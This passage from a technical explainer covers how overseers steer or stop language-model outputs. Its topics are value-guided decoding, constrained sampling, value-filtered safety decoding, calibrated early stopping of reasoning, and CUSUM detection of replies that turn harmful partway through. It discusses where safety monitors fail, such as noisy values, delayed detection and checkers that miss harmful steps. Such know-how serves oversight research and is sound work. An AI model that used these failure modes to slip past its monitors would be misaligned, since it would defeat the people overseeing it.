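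If the first model's other nine attempts had gone worse instead, the prefix might have ranked first and survived the cut, even though its chance of success was still 20%. But with the ranking rule, unlike the others, the operator knows how many outputs will remain after each check and can plan memory use in advance.

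## Steering the next words instead of stopping

In value-guided decoding, an overseer uses an estimate of V for each possible next word to make the model more likely to choose words that lead to a good ending. An overseer that only abandons, restarts or continues an output does not change how the model chooses words.

Suppose a model writes its output in two blocks. The first is A or B with equal probability. Outputs that open with A end well 90% of the time, and outputs that open with B end well 10% of the time. The decoder multiplies each block's probability by the value of the prefix it creates, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. It then divides both by their sum, 0.5, so that they add up to 1. The model now opens with A 90% of the time. In general,

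guided probability = model's probability × V after the token / V before the token.

The divisor is V before the token because, by the martingale property, the products add up to exactly that.

When the decoder does this at every token, each V appears once on top and once below, so they cancel. Only the final outcome Y and the starting value V₀ remain:

guided probability of an output = model's probability × Y / V₀.

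Bad outputs get probability zero. With V₀ at 0.5, every good output becomes twice as likely, so the good outputs keep their relative frequencies. The result is the model's own distribution conditional on a good ending.

### Where the resampling happens

An overseer without values can get good endings by resampling if it can recognise them, but what it produces depends on where it resamples. It could restart from the prompt after each failure, or keep the first block and resample the second until the output ends well.

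| Method | Accepted outputs that open with A | Average blocks written |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the prompt | 90% | 4 |
| Resample only the second block | 50% | 6.6 |
| Guide with exact values | 90% | 2 |

Resampling only the second block never discards B as the first block, even though finding an acceptable second block after B takes ten tries on average. Half the accepted outputs therefore start with B, although only a tenth of the model's good outputs do.

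This may not matter if every accepted output is good. But suppose the final check also passes one in twenty bad outputs. Then 4.8% of accepted outputs are bad with restarts, compared with 16% when the overseer resamples the second block. The rate is higher because an overseer that keeps retrying B sends many bad outputs to the check, and the check passes some of them by mistake.

Errors of this kind also build up when a checker approves every step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the probability that a chain of n steps fails as 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of accepted steps that are wrong. If steps are right 90% of the time and go through the same imperfect check, q is 0.55% and a ten-step chain fails 5.4% of the time.

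Restarting gives the right mix of outputs, but it can take a long time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that in one case only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied a required grammar. Programs that need valid code or data therefore usually block any token that would immediately break the rules. This amounts to guidance with a crude value, which is 1 if the prefix is still valid and 0 otherwise.

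*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows the resulting bias with three binary digits, of which exactly one must be 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. Both first digits are allowed, so blocking picks each half the time, which gives 100 probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Without blocking, the chance of ending with a valid string is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1. Guidance with these true values would choose 0 two-thirds of the time, as it should. The bias is much larger in an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), where blocking gives probability 1/2 to a first token that should have 1/17.

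Weights can correct the mix afterwards. If each output that opens with A counts 0.9 and each that opens with B counts 0.1, A again makes up 90% of the total. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses weights like these at every token. The weight Z is the probability that the model's next token satisfies the constraint, so finding a valid token by trial takes 1/Z draws on average. A low Z can also mean that the output has almost no valid continuation, as when no word may exceed five letters and a sentence has reached "fixed mortg". The system writes many outputs in parallel, and periodically duplicates those with high weights and drops those with low ones.

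One divided by the number of draws needed to get a valid token is a biased estimate of Z. It averages 0.69 when Z is 0.5. Lipkin and colleagues remove the bias by drawing until a second valid token appears. In the simplest version, the estimate is 1/(n + 1), where n is the total number of rejected tokens.

### Graded rewards need a soft value

When the reward is a grade, a decoder usually aims to raise the expected reward without moving far from the model's own distribution. The standard measure of that movement is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the guided outputs have become. Maximising the expected reward r minus β times the KL divergence gives

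guided probability of an output ∝ model's probability × e^(r/β).

A smaller β means stronger steering. To reach this target one token at a time, the decoder multiplies each token's probability by e^(Q/β), where Q is the soft value of the resulting prefix:

Q = β × ln E[e^(r/β)],

with the expectation taken over the model's own continuations. The ordinary, or hard, value is simply E[r].

Suppose opening C always leads to a reward of 0.5, and opening D leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a hard value of 0.5, but with β at 0.25, the soft value is 0.5 for C and 0.83 for D. If the model chooses the openings equally often, the target distribution opens with D 79% of the time, while a decoder that uses hard values stays at 50%. D is better because the decoder keeps steering after the opening, so it can usually reach the reward of 1. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the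 soft value lies between the average and the maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) nevertheless put the hard value in the exponent in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. Their formula exactly solves a different problem, which weighs the expected gain from each token against the change in that token's distribution. They define this gain by assuming that the unguided model writes everything after the token. They acknowledge that this is more restrictive than optimising whole outputs.

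The difference also matters for yes-or-no goals. When the probabilities are multiplied by V, the adjustment depends on the ratio between two values, but with e^(λV) it depends on the gap between them. With λ at 2.75, the exponential form happens to give A its correct 90%. On a harder problem, where A succeeds 9% of the time and B 1%, A should still get 90%, but the same λ gives it only 55%.

### From rhyming couplets to blocks of text

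In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) applied the yes-or-no formula to GPT2-Medium, a small model for its time. They trained classifiers on prefixes labelled by whether the finished text had the desired property. The classifiers therefore predict whether the finished text will have the property, even when the prefix shows no sign of it. In one couplet, where the second line had to rhyme with "fear", the guided model wrote "pretty" first, which left room for "clear" as the tenth syllable.

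The test was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT2-Medium alone never succeeded, and a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time. With guidance the rate was 44%, about the same as the 45% of Shakespeare's own lines that passed the automatic check. But the guided lines were less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, rose from 44 to 71.

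Mudgal and colleagues used a similar scorer with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and introduced a version that works on blocks of M tokens. The model samples K candidates for the next block, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. This matched the reward of ordinary best-of-K with as little as a tenth of the candidates. It can also show a reader the first block after M tokens, whereas best-of-K has to finish every candidate first.

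Keeping the best block steers the output more strongly than the formula does. With A and B, a decoder that samples four first blocks will find at least one A 94% of the time, and one that samples eight almost always will, so good outputs that open with B practically disappear.

The two versions also differ in how much computation they need. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, which means 200,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) likewise scores only the top candidates. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer rates every possible next token in a single pass, so it needs 1,000 passes for the same text. With eight candidates for each block of 50 tokens, the decoder needs 160 scores, but the model has to write 8,000 tokens.

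In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a scorer trained directly on prefixes worked well for choosing between blocks but had little effect when used to choose single tokens. For tokens, a better signal was how much more probable the text was under a fine-tuned model than under the same model before tuning. Using both raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5% to 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. Each token then required a pass through three models, and a fourth model was run at the end of each block.

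### How small errors in the values multiply

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains why guidance can go wrong even with good estimates. In its example, a model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and an output is good if it contains no c. If the verifier's values are exact, the guided model writes a and b equally often. If the verifier overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the guided model writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

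This error is small for one letter, but it makes an output of all a's 1.6 times too probable at ten letters and 105 times too probable at a hundred. The guided distribution and the correct one overlap by about 94% for ten letters, 81% for a hundred and 45% for a thousand. Every output is still good, since the verifier never approves a c, but the good outputs occur in the wrong proportions.

An error that scales every alternative's value by the same factor does no harm, because dividing by the sum cancels it. If the verifier halved both values in the first example, to 0.45 and 0.05, the decoder would still choose A 90% of the time. The same cancellation prevents guidance from using information that arrives late. Suppose the verifier detects the slip in step four of the ten-step solution only once step five is written. When the model chooses step four, the wrong version scores as well as the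 right one. When it chooses step five, every version scores low, so the low scores have no effect after the division. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a delay of a single step can leave the model's distribution exactly as it was without guidance.

They also show that errors do not multiply if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimates are the exact values for some other goal. Values computed from the probabilities of two models always have this property, which may explain why they worked better on single tokens. Nothing guarantees that a separately trained scorer has it. Rashid and colleagues showed that a scorer trained only on finished texts could even give every unfinished prefix the same score, in which case guidance would change nothing before the last token.

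Guidance also produces prefixes that the model would rarely write alone, so the verifier has seen few like them in training. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating new text with the guided model and retraining the scorer on it, for two rounds in all. With GPT-4 as the judge, the result beat the unguided model in 77.5% of dialogue comparisons. However, the retrained score estimates how well the *guided* model will finish, and the formulas above require the value under the original model. Estimating that value would require the original model to write the continuations from the new prefixes.

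### A walk that can delete text

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues proposed in October 2025 is to let the decoder delete text as well as add it. Their method, VGB, adapts an algorithm that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. It begins with an empty output and makes a series of random moves. Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device that ensures the walk settles down. Otherwise it chooses between deleting the last step and adding a new one, with these weights:

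delete the last step: estimated value of the current prefix,

add a particular step: model's probability of that step × estimated value of the new prefix.

The verifier that detects the slip one step late still gives the prefix 0.5 after step four, but it gives every version of step five 0.2. The weight for deleting is 0.5 and the weights for adding sum to 0.2, so when the walk moves, it deletes step four 71% of the time, and the late warning now has an effect. With a perfect verifier, V at every unfinished prefix would equal the average of the next values, so the two weights would be equal. The walk would then be slow because it would still go backwards half the time.

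Errors in the verifier's estimates for unfinished outputs affect how long the walk takes but don't distort its result. Each prefix is linked to the prefix one step shorter and to all those one step longer. A link's weight is the model's probability of writing the longer prefix multiplied by that prefix's estimated value. The walk picks links in proportion to their weights, and over a long run it spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete output has only one link, whose weight is the output's probability times its true reward. The relative frequencies of complete outputs are therefore correct even when the estimates for unfinished ones are wrong.

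The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For outputs of H steps, the walk then comes as close as desired to the correct distribution after a number of moves proportional to

H² × (1 + ε)⁴,

ignoring constants and logarithms. If values may be wrong by a factor of two, the second term is 16, however long the output is. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the decoder has to repeat it about H times, which makes the total H³. A modification brings this back to H². For ten reasoning steps that is on the order of a hundred moves, but for a thousand separate tokens it is a million.

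The assumption is stricter than it sounds. If a prefix has one chance in a thousand of success, an estimate of 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, although it would score very well on most measures of accuracy. A prefix with no chance must get an estimate of zero. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, with a much weaker guarantee, that assumes a limit only on the average error and doesn't require an exact final reward. With ten steps, an average error factor of two and a 10% allowance for exceptions, a typical good output could be up to 19,200 times too rare.

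The experiments were small. On the task with a, b and c, this time with trained values, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than ordinary guidance, and its advantage grew with length. In another task, a small model trained from scratch completed strings of nested brackets, starting from sixteen round brackets, which were rare in its training data. None of the block-based methods, which used up to 32 candidates per block, beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

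In a third task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function. Compared with ordinary guidance, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92.2 to 69.8. It made little difference to the types of object in the tests or to the share of distinct tests (37.4% against 37.0%). The same model also wrote sentences without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences from VGB more coherent than those from a decoder that only blocked the letter. These gains generally took more computation. To save time, the experiments stopped each walk at the first complete output. The theorems don't cover this shortcut, and it could bias the results.

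An operator who wants any good output, regardless of the mix of outputs the method produces, can use a faster method. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, prove that the fastest method resamples only the latest step, repeating it until the expected number of steps to success falls, and never returns to earlier steps. Suppose each of ten steps leads to a dead end half the time, and the overseer recognises dead ends at once. Resampling the failed step takes 20 steps on average, while restarting from the prompt takes 2,046. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a version of this method solved 81% of problems, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, and used 20% fewer tokens. But Azarmehr and colleagues also show that even small errors in the estimates can make any efficient method fail if they occur in the worst places.

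Deleting from the end is slow when the mistake is near the beginning. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) extends the walk to models that fill in blanks in any order, so it can erase a faulty token and keep the text after it. This method repaired bracket strings with near-perfect accuracy in far fewer moves. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) applies the idea to images and robot paths, where a move back adds noise instead of deleting tokens. The final distribution is again correct even when the intermediate scores are wrong, but it can be biased if the forward and backward moves don't match exactly.

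### Filtering out low-value tokens

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) introduces value-filtered decoding, a method between steering and stopping. The decoder samples from the model as usual, but rejects any token that would take the prefix value below a threshold c and draws another. All other tokens keep their relative probabilities. In the paper's experiments, a good output is a safe one, and V is the probability that the finished reply will be safe.

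The filter intervenes unnecessarily when it rejects a token in a reply that would have turned out safe. If the values are exact, the earlier bound on how many good outputs a threshold loses also limits how often this happens. For example, if 84% of replies are safe and c is 0.1, the filter alters at most 2.1% of the safe ones. An unnecessary intervention also does less damage than wrongly rejecting a whole reply, because the reply continues with a different word.

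A filter with exact values always has a next token it can accept, because a prefix with V at or above c has at least one next token that keeps V at or above c. It also makes every reply safe, since V is 0 or 1 after the last token. But it doesn't reproduce the model's distribution of safe replies. With A and B, a threshold of 0.2 always gives A. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter accepts both and then resamples the second block until the reply is safe, so A stays at 50%.

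In practice, a small network estimates the values from the generating model's internal state. Einbinder and colleagues set c by applying conformal risk control to safe replies, so that the limit on unnecessary interventions holds even when the estimates are wrong. The decoder draws a fixed number of candidates and takes the highest-scoring one if none passes. They tested the method on the small open models Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. At similar levels of safety, the filtered replies stayed closer to the originals than replies from three steering methods, including controlled decoding.

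They then added random noise to the values. The table shows the share of harmless replies on three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | No steering | Filter | Filter, heavy noise | Controlled decoding | Controlled decoding, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87% |

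The filter gave safer replies than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and Einbinder and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. But it was already ahead without noise, and on two of the three sets the noise worsened its results more than those of controlled decoding. The settings also favoured the filter. It could intervene in 45% to 85% of safe replies, while controlled decoding ran at the weakest strength they tried, λ = 0.2. At that strength, errors in the values can shift at most 10% of the probability at each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged safety for both the training labels and the evaluation, so the filter may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

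### Tests and guidance compared

| | Sequential test | Value-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Likelihood ratio or worst score of the text so far | Values of the possible next steps, relative to one another |
| Guarantee | At most a share alpha of good outputs abandoned | The model's own distribution of good outputs, if the values are exact |
| Computation | One score per checkpoint; saves the rest of each abandoned output | Scores for many candidates; saves nothing on a single output |
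| Effect on good outputs | Loses some, leaves the others as written | Abandons none, but may change their wording and their mix |
| Effect of wrong values | Lower power; a calibrated limit on false rejections still holds | Bias that can multiply with length |

Stopping tests and guidance are sensitive to different verifier errors. A calibrated threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave the rejections unchanged, but it would make guidance choose A 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. Conversely, a verifier that scores all text too low at step six doesn't harm guidance, because the error cancels, but it can cause enough false rejections at that step to use up a test's allowance.

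Tests and guidance also need different access to the model. A test can run on the text alone, which may be all an overseer gets from a commercial model. Guiding token by token requires the model's probabilities, and guiding block by block requires the ability to continue from a chosen prefix.

An operator can guide the model and also abandon outputs that still look bad. The operator then needs to recalibrate the threshold on a new set of outputs from the guided model, because guidance raises the scores of both good and bad outputs. The test should preferably use a different verifier from the one used for guidance. Guidance favours outputs that its verifier rates highly, so the remaining bad outputs will tend to be ones that verifier overrates, and a test based on the same scores would miss many of them.

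## Stopping because the answer is ready or harm has appeared

Sometimes the overseer only has to detect that the prefix already contains the answer or harmful content, without forecasting how the text will end.

### Reading an answer from unfinished reasoning

An overseer can check what answer a model's reasoning supports so far by copying the partial output, ending the reasoning in the copy and having the model answer at once. The original reasoning can continue undisturbed. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a question about two people whose ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The model had to find the older person's age in ten years, which is 109.

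| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, so stopping at 512 would have saved about half of them. But an overseer doesn't know that 109 is right. A rule that stops when two provisional answers in a row agree would stop at token 128 with 99, which is the person's present age, while one that waits for three in a row would get 109 but save only 36 tokens, because it would stop at token 1,024.

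### Stopping when the answer is stable

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's internal activations to predict whether its current answer matches the one it would give if it finished reasoning. The system stops the reasoning when the predicted chance of a match is high enough.

They chose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general method for limiting error rates. It tests thresholds from the most cautious to the most permissive, using the same test as high-probability risk control. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the one before it.

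On held-out problems from the collection used for training, the method saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without losing accuracy. On three other benchmarks it saved at most 20%. A probe trained to predict whether the answer was *correct* stopped too readily, which Wu and colleagues attribute to problems that the model never solves.

The guarantee covers agreement with the model's own final answer. If the model would have ended with 353 as the factor of 2019⁸ + 1, stopping early with 353 counts as a success. Calibration is easier because it needs no answer key, but the operator has to accept the model's ordinary error rate.

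Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, extended the method with a probe that keeps learning during each solution. After scoring a step, the system trains the probe as if that step were not yet a good place to stop, so the score tends to rise only when a later step looks different from the earlier ones. With a 10% limit on errors, the method saved 47.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's computation when the training labels recorded correctness and 40.7% when they recorded agreement with the final answer. On MATH-500, which was not in the training data, it saved 67.0% with correctness labels, compared with 24.8% for a fixed probe. The calibration covers the whole procedure, including the updates, but its formal guarantee still requires new problems to resemble the calibration problems.

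### Giving up as well as finishing

A rule that stops only when the model is confident in its answer saves no computation on problems the model cannot solve, because the model never becomes confident. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second threshold. The system stops and answers when the model's confidence in its provisional answer reaches the upper threshold, and gives up when confidence falls to the lower one.

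A fixed lower threshold would catch only attempts whose confidence drops. Hopeless attempts often just stay where they are, so the lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the model writes:

low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−c(n − sB))).

Here n is the number of tokens so far, B is the token budget, s sets where the curve is halfway up and c sets its steepness. Suppose the curve runs from 0 to 0.9 over a budget of 10,000 tokens, with s at 0.5 and c at 0.001. The model then needs a confidence above 0.04 to continue past token 2,000, above 0.45 at token 5,000 and above 0.86 at token 8,000. An attempt whose confidence stays at 0.3 ends after about 4,300 tokens.

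Each threshold has its own measure of error, or loss. The upper threshold's loss is 1 if the system stops with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The lower threshold's loss is the fraction of checkpoints, from the current one onward, at which the provisional answer would have been right. If the system gives up at the fourth of ten checkpoints and the answer would have been right at the last three, the loss is 3/7, or about 0.43.

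The second measure understates the loss when the model would have solved a problem late. If the system gives up at the first checkpoint on a problem that the model would have solved at the tenth, the whole solution is lost, but the measured loss is only 0.1. In the extreme case, an average loss of 5% could mean that the system gave up on half of all problems just before the model would have solved them.

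### How the two thresholds get their values

For each candidate threshold, the method measures the average loss on n calibration problems and adds a safety margin,

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is again the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration set. A threshold passes if the total is within the operator's limit. Among those that pass, the method picks the one that wastes the fewest reasoning steps. It sets the upper threshold first, then the lower one with the upper held fixed.

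The margin is large for small calibration sets. With δ at 0.05 and 50 problems, it is 0.17, so even a threshold that made no errors cannot pass a limit below 17%. A 5% limit requires at least 600 problems, whereas Learn-then-Test needs only 59 when every loss is 0 or 1, as it is for the upper threshold. The margin is valid only for a threshold chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues note that searching over many candidates would require a stricter δ, but they kept the simpler margin and checked the error rates on new problems.

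In those checks, Qwen3-8B's error rates stayed below the limit with the margin and often exceeded it without one. The checks used 40 random splits of 1,011 AIME problems, with 50 problems in each split for calibration. The lower threshold was less robust than the upper one. Its error rate could exceed the limit when the calibration problems led to shorter reasoning than the test problems, because the curve's shape depends on how long reasoning normally takes.

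Giving up on attempts helped more when more of the problems were unsolvable. When three-quarters were solvable, the upper threshold provided nearly all the reduction in tokens. When half or more were unsolvable, many attempts never reached the upper confidence threshold and ran to the limit, so adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Most solvable problems stopped at the upper threshold, and most unsolvable ones stopped at the lower.

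The two thresholds resemble Wald's boundaries, but they work differently:

| | Wald's test | *Conformal Thinking* |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity compared with the boundaries | Evidence from all the scores so far | Confidence in the current answer |
| Crossing the upper boundary | Reject the output | Give the current answer |
| Crossing the lower boundary | Accept the output | Give up |
| Source of the boundaries | Two error rates and known score distributions | Errors on solved calibration problems |
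| Shape | Both constant | Upper constant, lower rising |

Wald's test assumes that the truth stays fixed as the evidence changes, but here the current answer can be wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next. The two boundaries also move closer together towards the end of the budget, as the best boundaries do for a test of limited length.

The thresholds also interact, because an attempt stopped at the lower threshold can no longer reach the upper one. This cannot increase the number of confident wrong answers, but it can increase their share among the answers given. Suppose that without the lower threshold, 100 attempts would end with a confident answer and 5 of those answers would be wrong. If the lower threshold removes 19 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, the wrong share rises from 5% to 6.2%. Wang and colleagues expect the share to rise only if new problems are so different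 that the lower threshold removes mostly solvable ones.

### An e-process without a calibration set

Thresholds set by calibration have to be reset for each model and type of problem. Lee, Han and Kim tried to avoid this in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) by using two e-processes, one for deciding when to give the current answer and one for deciding when to give up.

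The paper's best score measures stability by counting how many checkpoints in a row have produced the same provisional answer, up to eight, and dividing by eight. The first e-process is a bet that the score will exceed its own slow-moving average. At each checkpoint, the system multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λφ, where φ is the gap between the score and its average, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1/2 that depends only on earlier checkpoints. With the largest stake and a gap of 0.5, the money grows by 25% per checkpoint. Starting from 1, it passes 10, the threshold for an alpha of 10%, after eleven checkpoints. The second e-process is a bet that the score will fall.

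Ville's inequality limits how often either e-process reaches its threshold when its null hypothesis is true. For the first e-process, the null hypothesis is that the score has no tendency to exceed its average. Any answer that the model keeps repeating raises the score, whether it is right or wrong, so a stable wrong answer violates the null and the 10% limit no longer applies.

Lee and colleagues state this limitation and measure its effect. Under the null, the average final value of the first e-process would be at most 1. Across twelve combinations of three models and four sets of mathematics problems, their estimates ranged from 158 to 1,118. They also prove a weaker bound, alpha times that average, but it exceeds 100% even with alpha at 1%. With alpha at 10%, the method stopped at a wrong answer in 26% of all attempts when full reasoning would have given the right one, and with alpha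 at 1% it did so in 13%. Lowering alpha therefore makes the method more cautious, but alpha doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

With at most half of the usual tokens, the method did answer more problems correctly than the best version of *Conformal Thinking* (57.4% against 44.1%), though full reasoning reached 72.6%. When neither method could give up on a problem, their scores were closer, at 56.7% and 54.5%. The calibrated method had only 50 problems per split, so its safety margin probably explains part of the difference. The token counts include the provisional answers. Asking for one at every checkpoint through to the end would add 45% to 85% to the length of the original reasoning.

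### Enough information, right or wrong

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, state that their method, Sequential-EDFL, certifies sufficient information, not a correct answer. It compares the full model with a deliberately weakened version, such as the same model without the documents it retrieved. Each token's "lift" is the log of the ratio of its probability under the full model to its probability under the weakened one. Generation stops when an e-process built from the lift shows that enough information has accumulated.

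In the experiments, an output counted as sufficient if its answer matched the one the model would eventually give and the text ended at a complete sentence, so this again tests stability. With the limit on premature stops set at 10%, 8.3% of stops on GSM8K came too early. The method had to inflate its estimate of the noise to stay within the limit, and the rate was 12.4% without the inflation.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests, so the measured error rates are better evidence for the limit than the theorem is. The e-process compares the lift at each token with its expected value, which the method estimates from a running average. If those estimates were good enough to make it a true e-process for every output, then by Ville's inequality it would stop at most 10% of outputs, whether or not their answers were ready. Stopping so rarely could hardly save the 22% to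 28% of tokens that Shihab and colleagues report.

Between 13.2% and 22.7% of outputs with high lift were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Delaying the stop until a sentence ends and a simple verifier approves the answer reduced this rate from 18.5% to 10.9% on three of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, waiting for the verifier alone gave the right answer in 89.2% of stopped outputs, compared with 76.8% for Sequential-EDFL, but took 118 tokens instead of 84.

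### Which early stops count as mistakes

Dong, Qin and Shah use a definition closer to what most operators want. A question is lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly and the early stop does not. The share of lost questions is also an upper limit on the drop in accuracy. The definitions disagree about some simple cases:

| Answer at the stop | Answer after full reasoning | Thought Calibration | *Conformal Thinking*, upper threshold | Lost question |
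|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Fine | Mistake | Fine |
| Right | Wrong | Mistake | Fine | Fine |

Dong and colleagues used the lost-question limit to compare a learned stopping rule with a much simpler one that cuts off every question after the same number of tokens. The learned rule uses the model's confidence in its provisional answers, their stability and other signs. It counts stopping as safe when the model would get the question wrong anyway, so a single threshold can trigger a stop either because the answer is ready or because the question looks hopeless. The comparison covered 15 combinations of four open models and five benchmarks, with at most 5% of questions lost.

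On average, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens and the plain cutoff 20.5%. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved more than the cutoff on school arithmetic (50.6% against 33.6%) but less on MMLU-Pro (19.2% against 33.4%). Full reasoning got 18% to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, depending on the model, and a plain cutoff shortens the output on those questions without risking a correct answer.

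Rules based on a single signal saved less than the plain cutoff in 13 of the 15 combinations, even when the operator could choose among four such rules. If a signal occasionally indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, its threshold must be very strict to keep losses under 5%, and a strict threshold rarely stops an output early.

The learned rule also depends on cheap provisional answers. When rereading the prefix was priced at a quarter of the rate for new text, the plain cutoff was better everywhere than a learned rule that checked at all 14 checkpoints. Neither rule transfers reliably to a new task. When Dong and colleagues used a rule on a benchmark other than the one that set its threshold, it lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed this.

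### Questions that have no answer

Models seldom point out that a question lacks a necessary fact. The twelve models that Xie and colleagues tested on four sets of such questions declined to answer between 0.5% and 9% of the time. But their reasoning often contains phrases that express uncertainty, which is why the stopping rules described earlier count them.

Xie and colleagues found these 102 phrases by comparing reasoning about ordinary arithmetic problems with reasoning about the same problems after removing information. Calibration then uses only answerable questions, so the operator doesn't have to anticipate how users' questions might be incomplete.

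One of their rules treats the phrases like arrivals at a shop. If answerable questions produce a phrase every μ tokens on average, with standard deviation σ between arrivals, then the count N after t tokens gives the statistic

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³),

which is roughly normal for long texts. Suppose μ and σ are both 500. After 2,000 tokens, an answerable question should have produced about 4 phrases, with a standard deviation of 2. Ten phrases give a Z of 3, above the cutoff of 2.57 for ten checks at a total of 5%. The normal approximation is rough when the expected count is this low. If the phrases arrive at random, ten or more have a probability of 0.8%, and the rule allows only 0.5% per check.

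On unanswerable questions, this rule saved 38% to 63% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the version calibrated on each output's worst score saved 41% to 70%. Savings were lowest where models reasoned briefly, because many outputs ended before the first check at token 250. The two rules caught over 80% of what a classifier trained on the test questions could catch.

The guarantee applies only to the question, so it would still hold even if every answer to the questions the system lets through were wrong.

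### Text that turns harmful

While a solution is judged by its final answer, a harmful passage matters wherever it occurs. A long reply about household chemicals may be harmless for eight paragraphs and then explain how to make a poisonous gas. Wald's test assumes that all the scores come from the same population, so every harmless step counts as evidence that the whole text is harmless. But when a text can become harmful partway through, the early steps are weak evidence about the later ones.

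Statisticians call this problem change detection. A standard solution is the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, as Wald's test does, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + logarithm of the latest ratio).

The rule raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Resetting at zero has the same effect as testing every possible turning point and keeping the one with the strongest evidence.

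Suppose a checker flags 10% of harmless steps and 30% of harmful ones. As in the earlier example, a flag adds 1.10 and a clean step subtracts 0.25. The table shows how many flags in a row each rule needs to reach a threshold of 2.89, assuming Wald's test has no lower boundary that would end it early.

| Clean steps before the text turns | Wald's sum | Flags needed by Wald's sum | Flags needed by CUSUM |
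|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | −5.0 | 8 | 3 |

CUSUM reacts faster than Wald's sum but raises more false alarms. By Ville's inequality, the probability that Wald's sum ever raises a false alarm at this threshold is at most 1/18, or 5.6%, for a harmless text of any length. CUSUM starts afresh every time it returns to zero, so it will eventually raise a false alarm in a long enough text. With this checker, it raises one about every 230 harmless steps on average, and roughly a third of harmless 100-step replies would trigger one.

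CUSUM therefore needs its own threshold. The operator can calibrate it on the highest sum each harmless text reaches, as with worst scores. The calibration texts must be as long as the real ones.

Even at 2.89, the rule takes about 16 steps on average to detect that a text has become harmful, because the checker often fails to flag harmful steps. The model could finish writing the instructions in that time. A better checker would shorten the delay much more than a better rule would.

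### Monitoring every token

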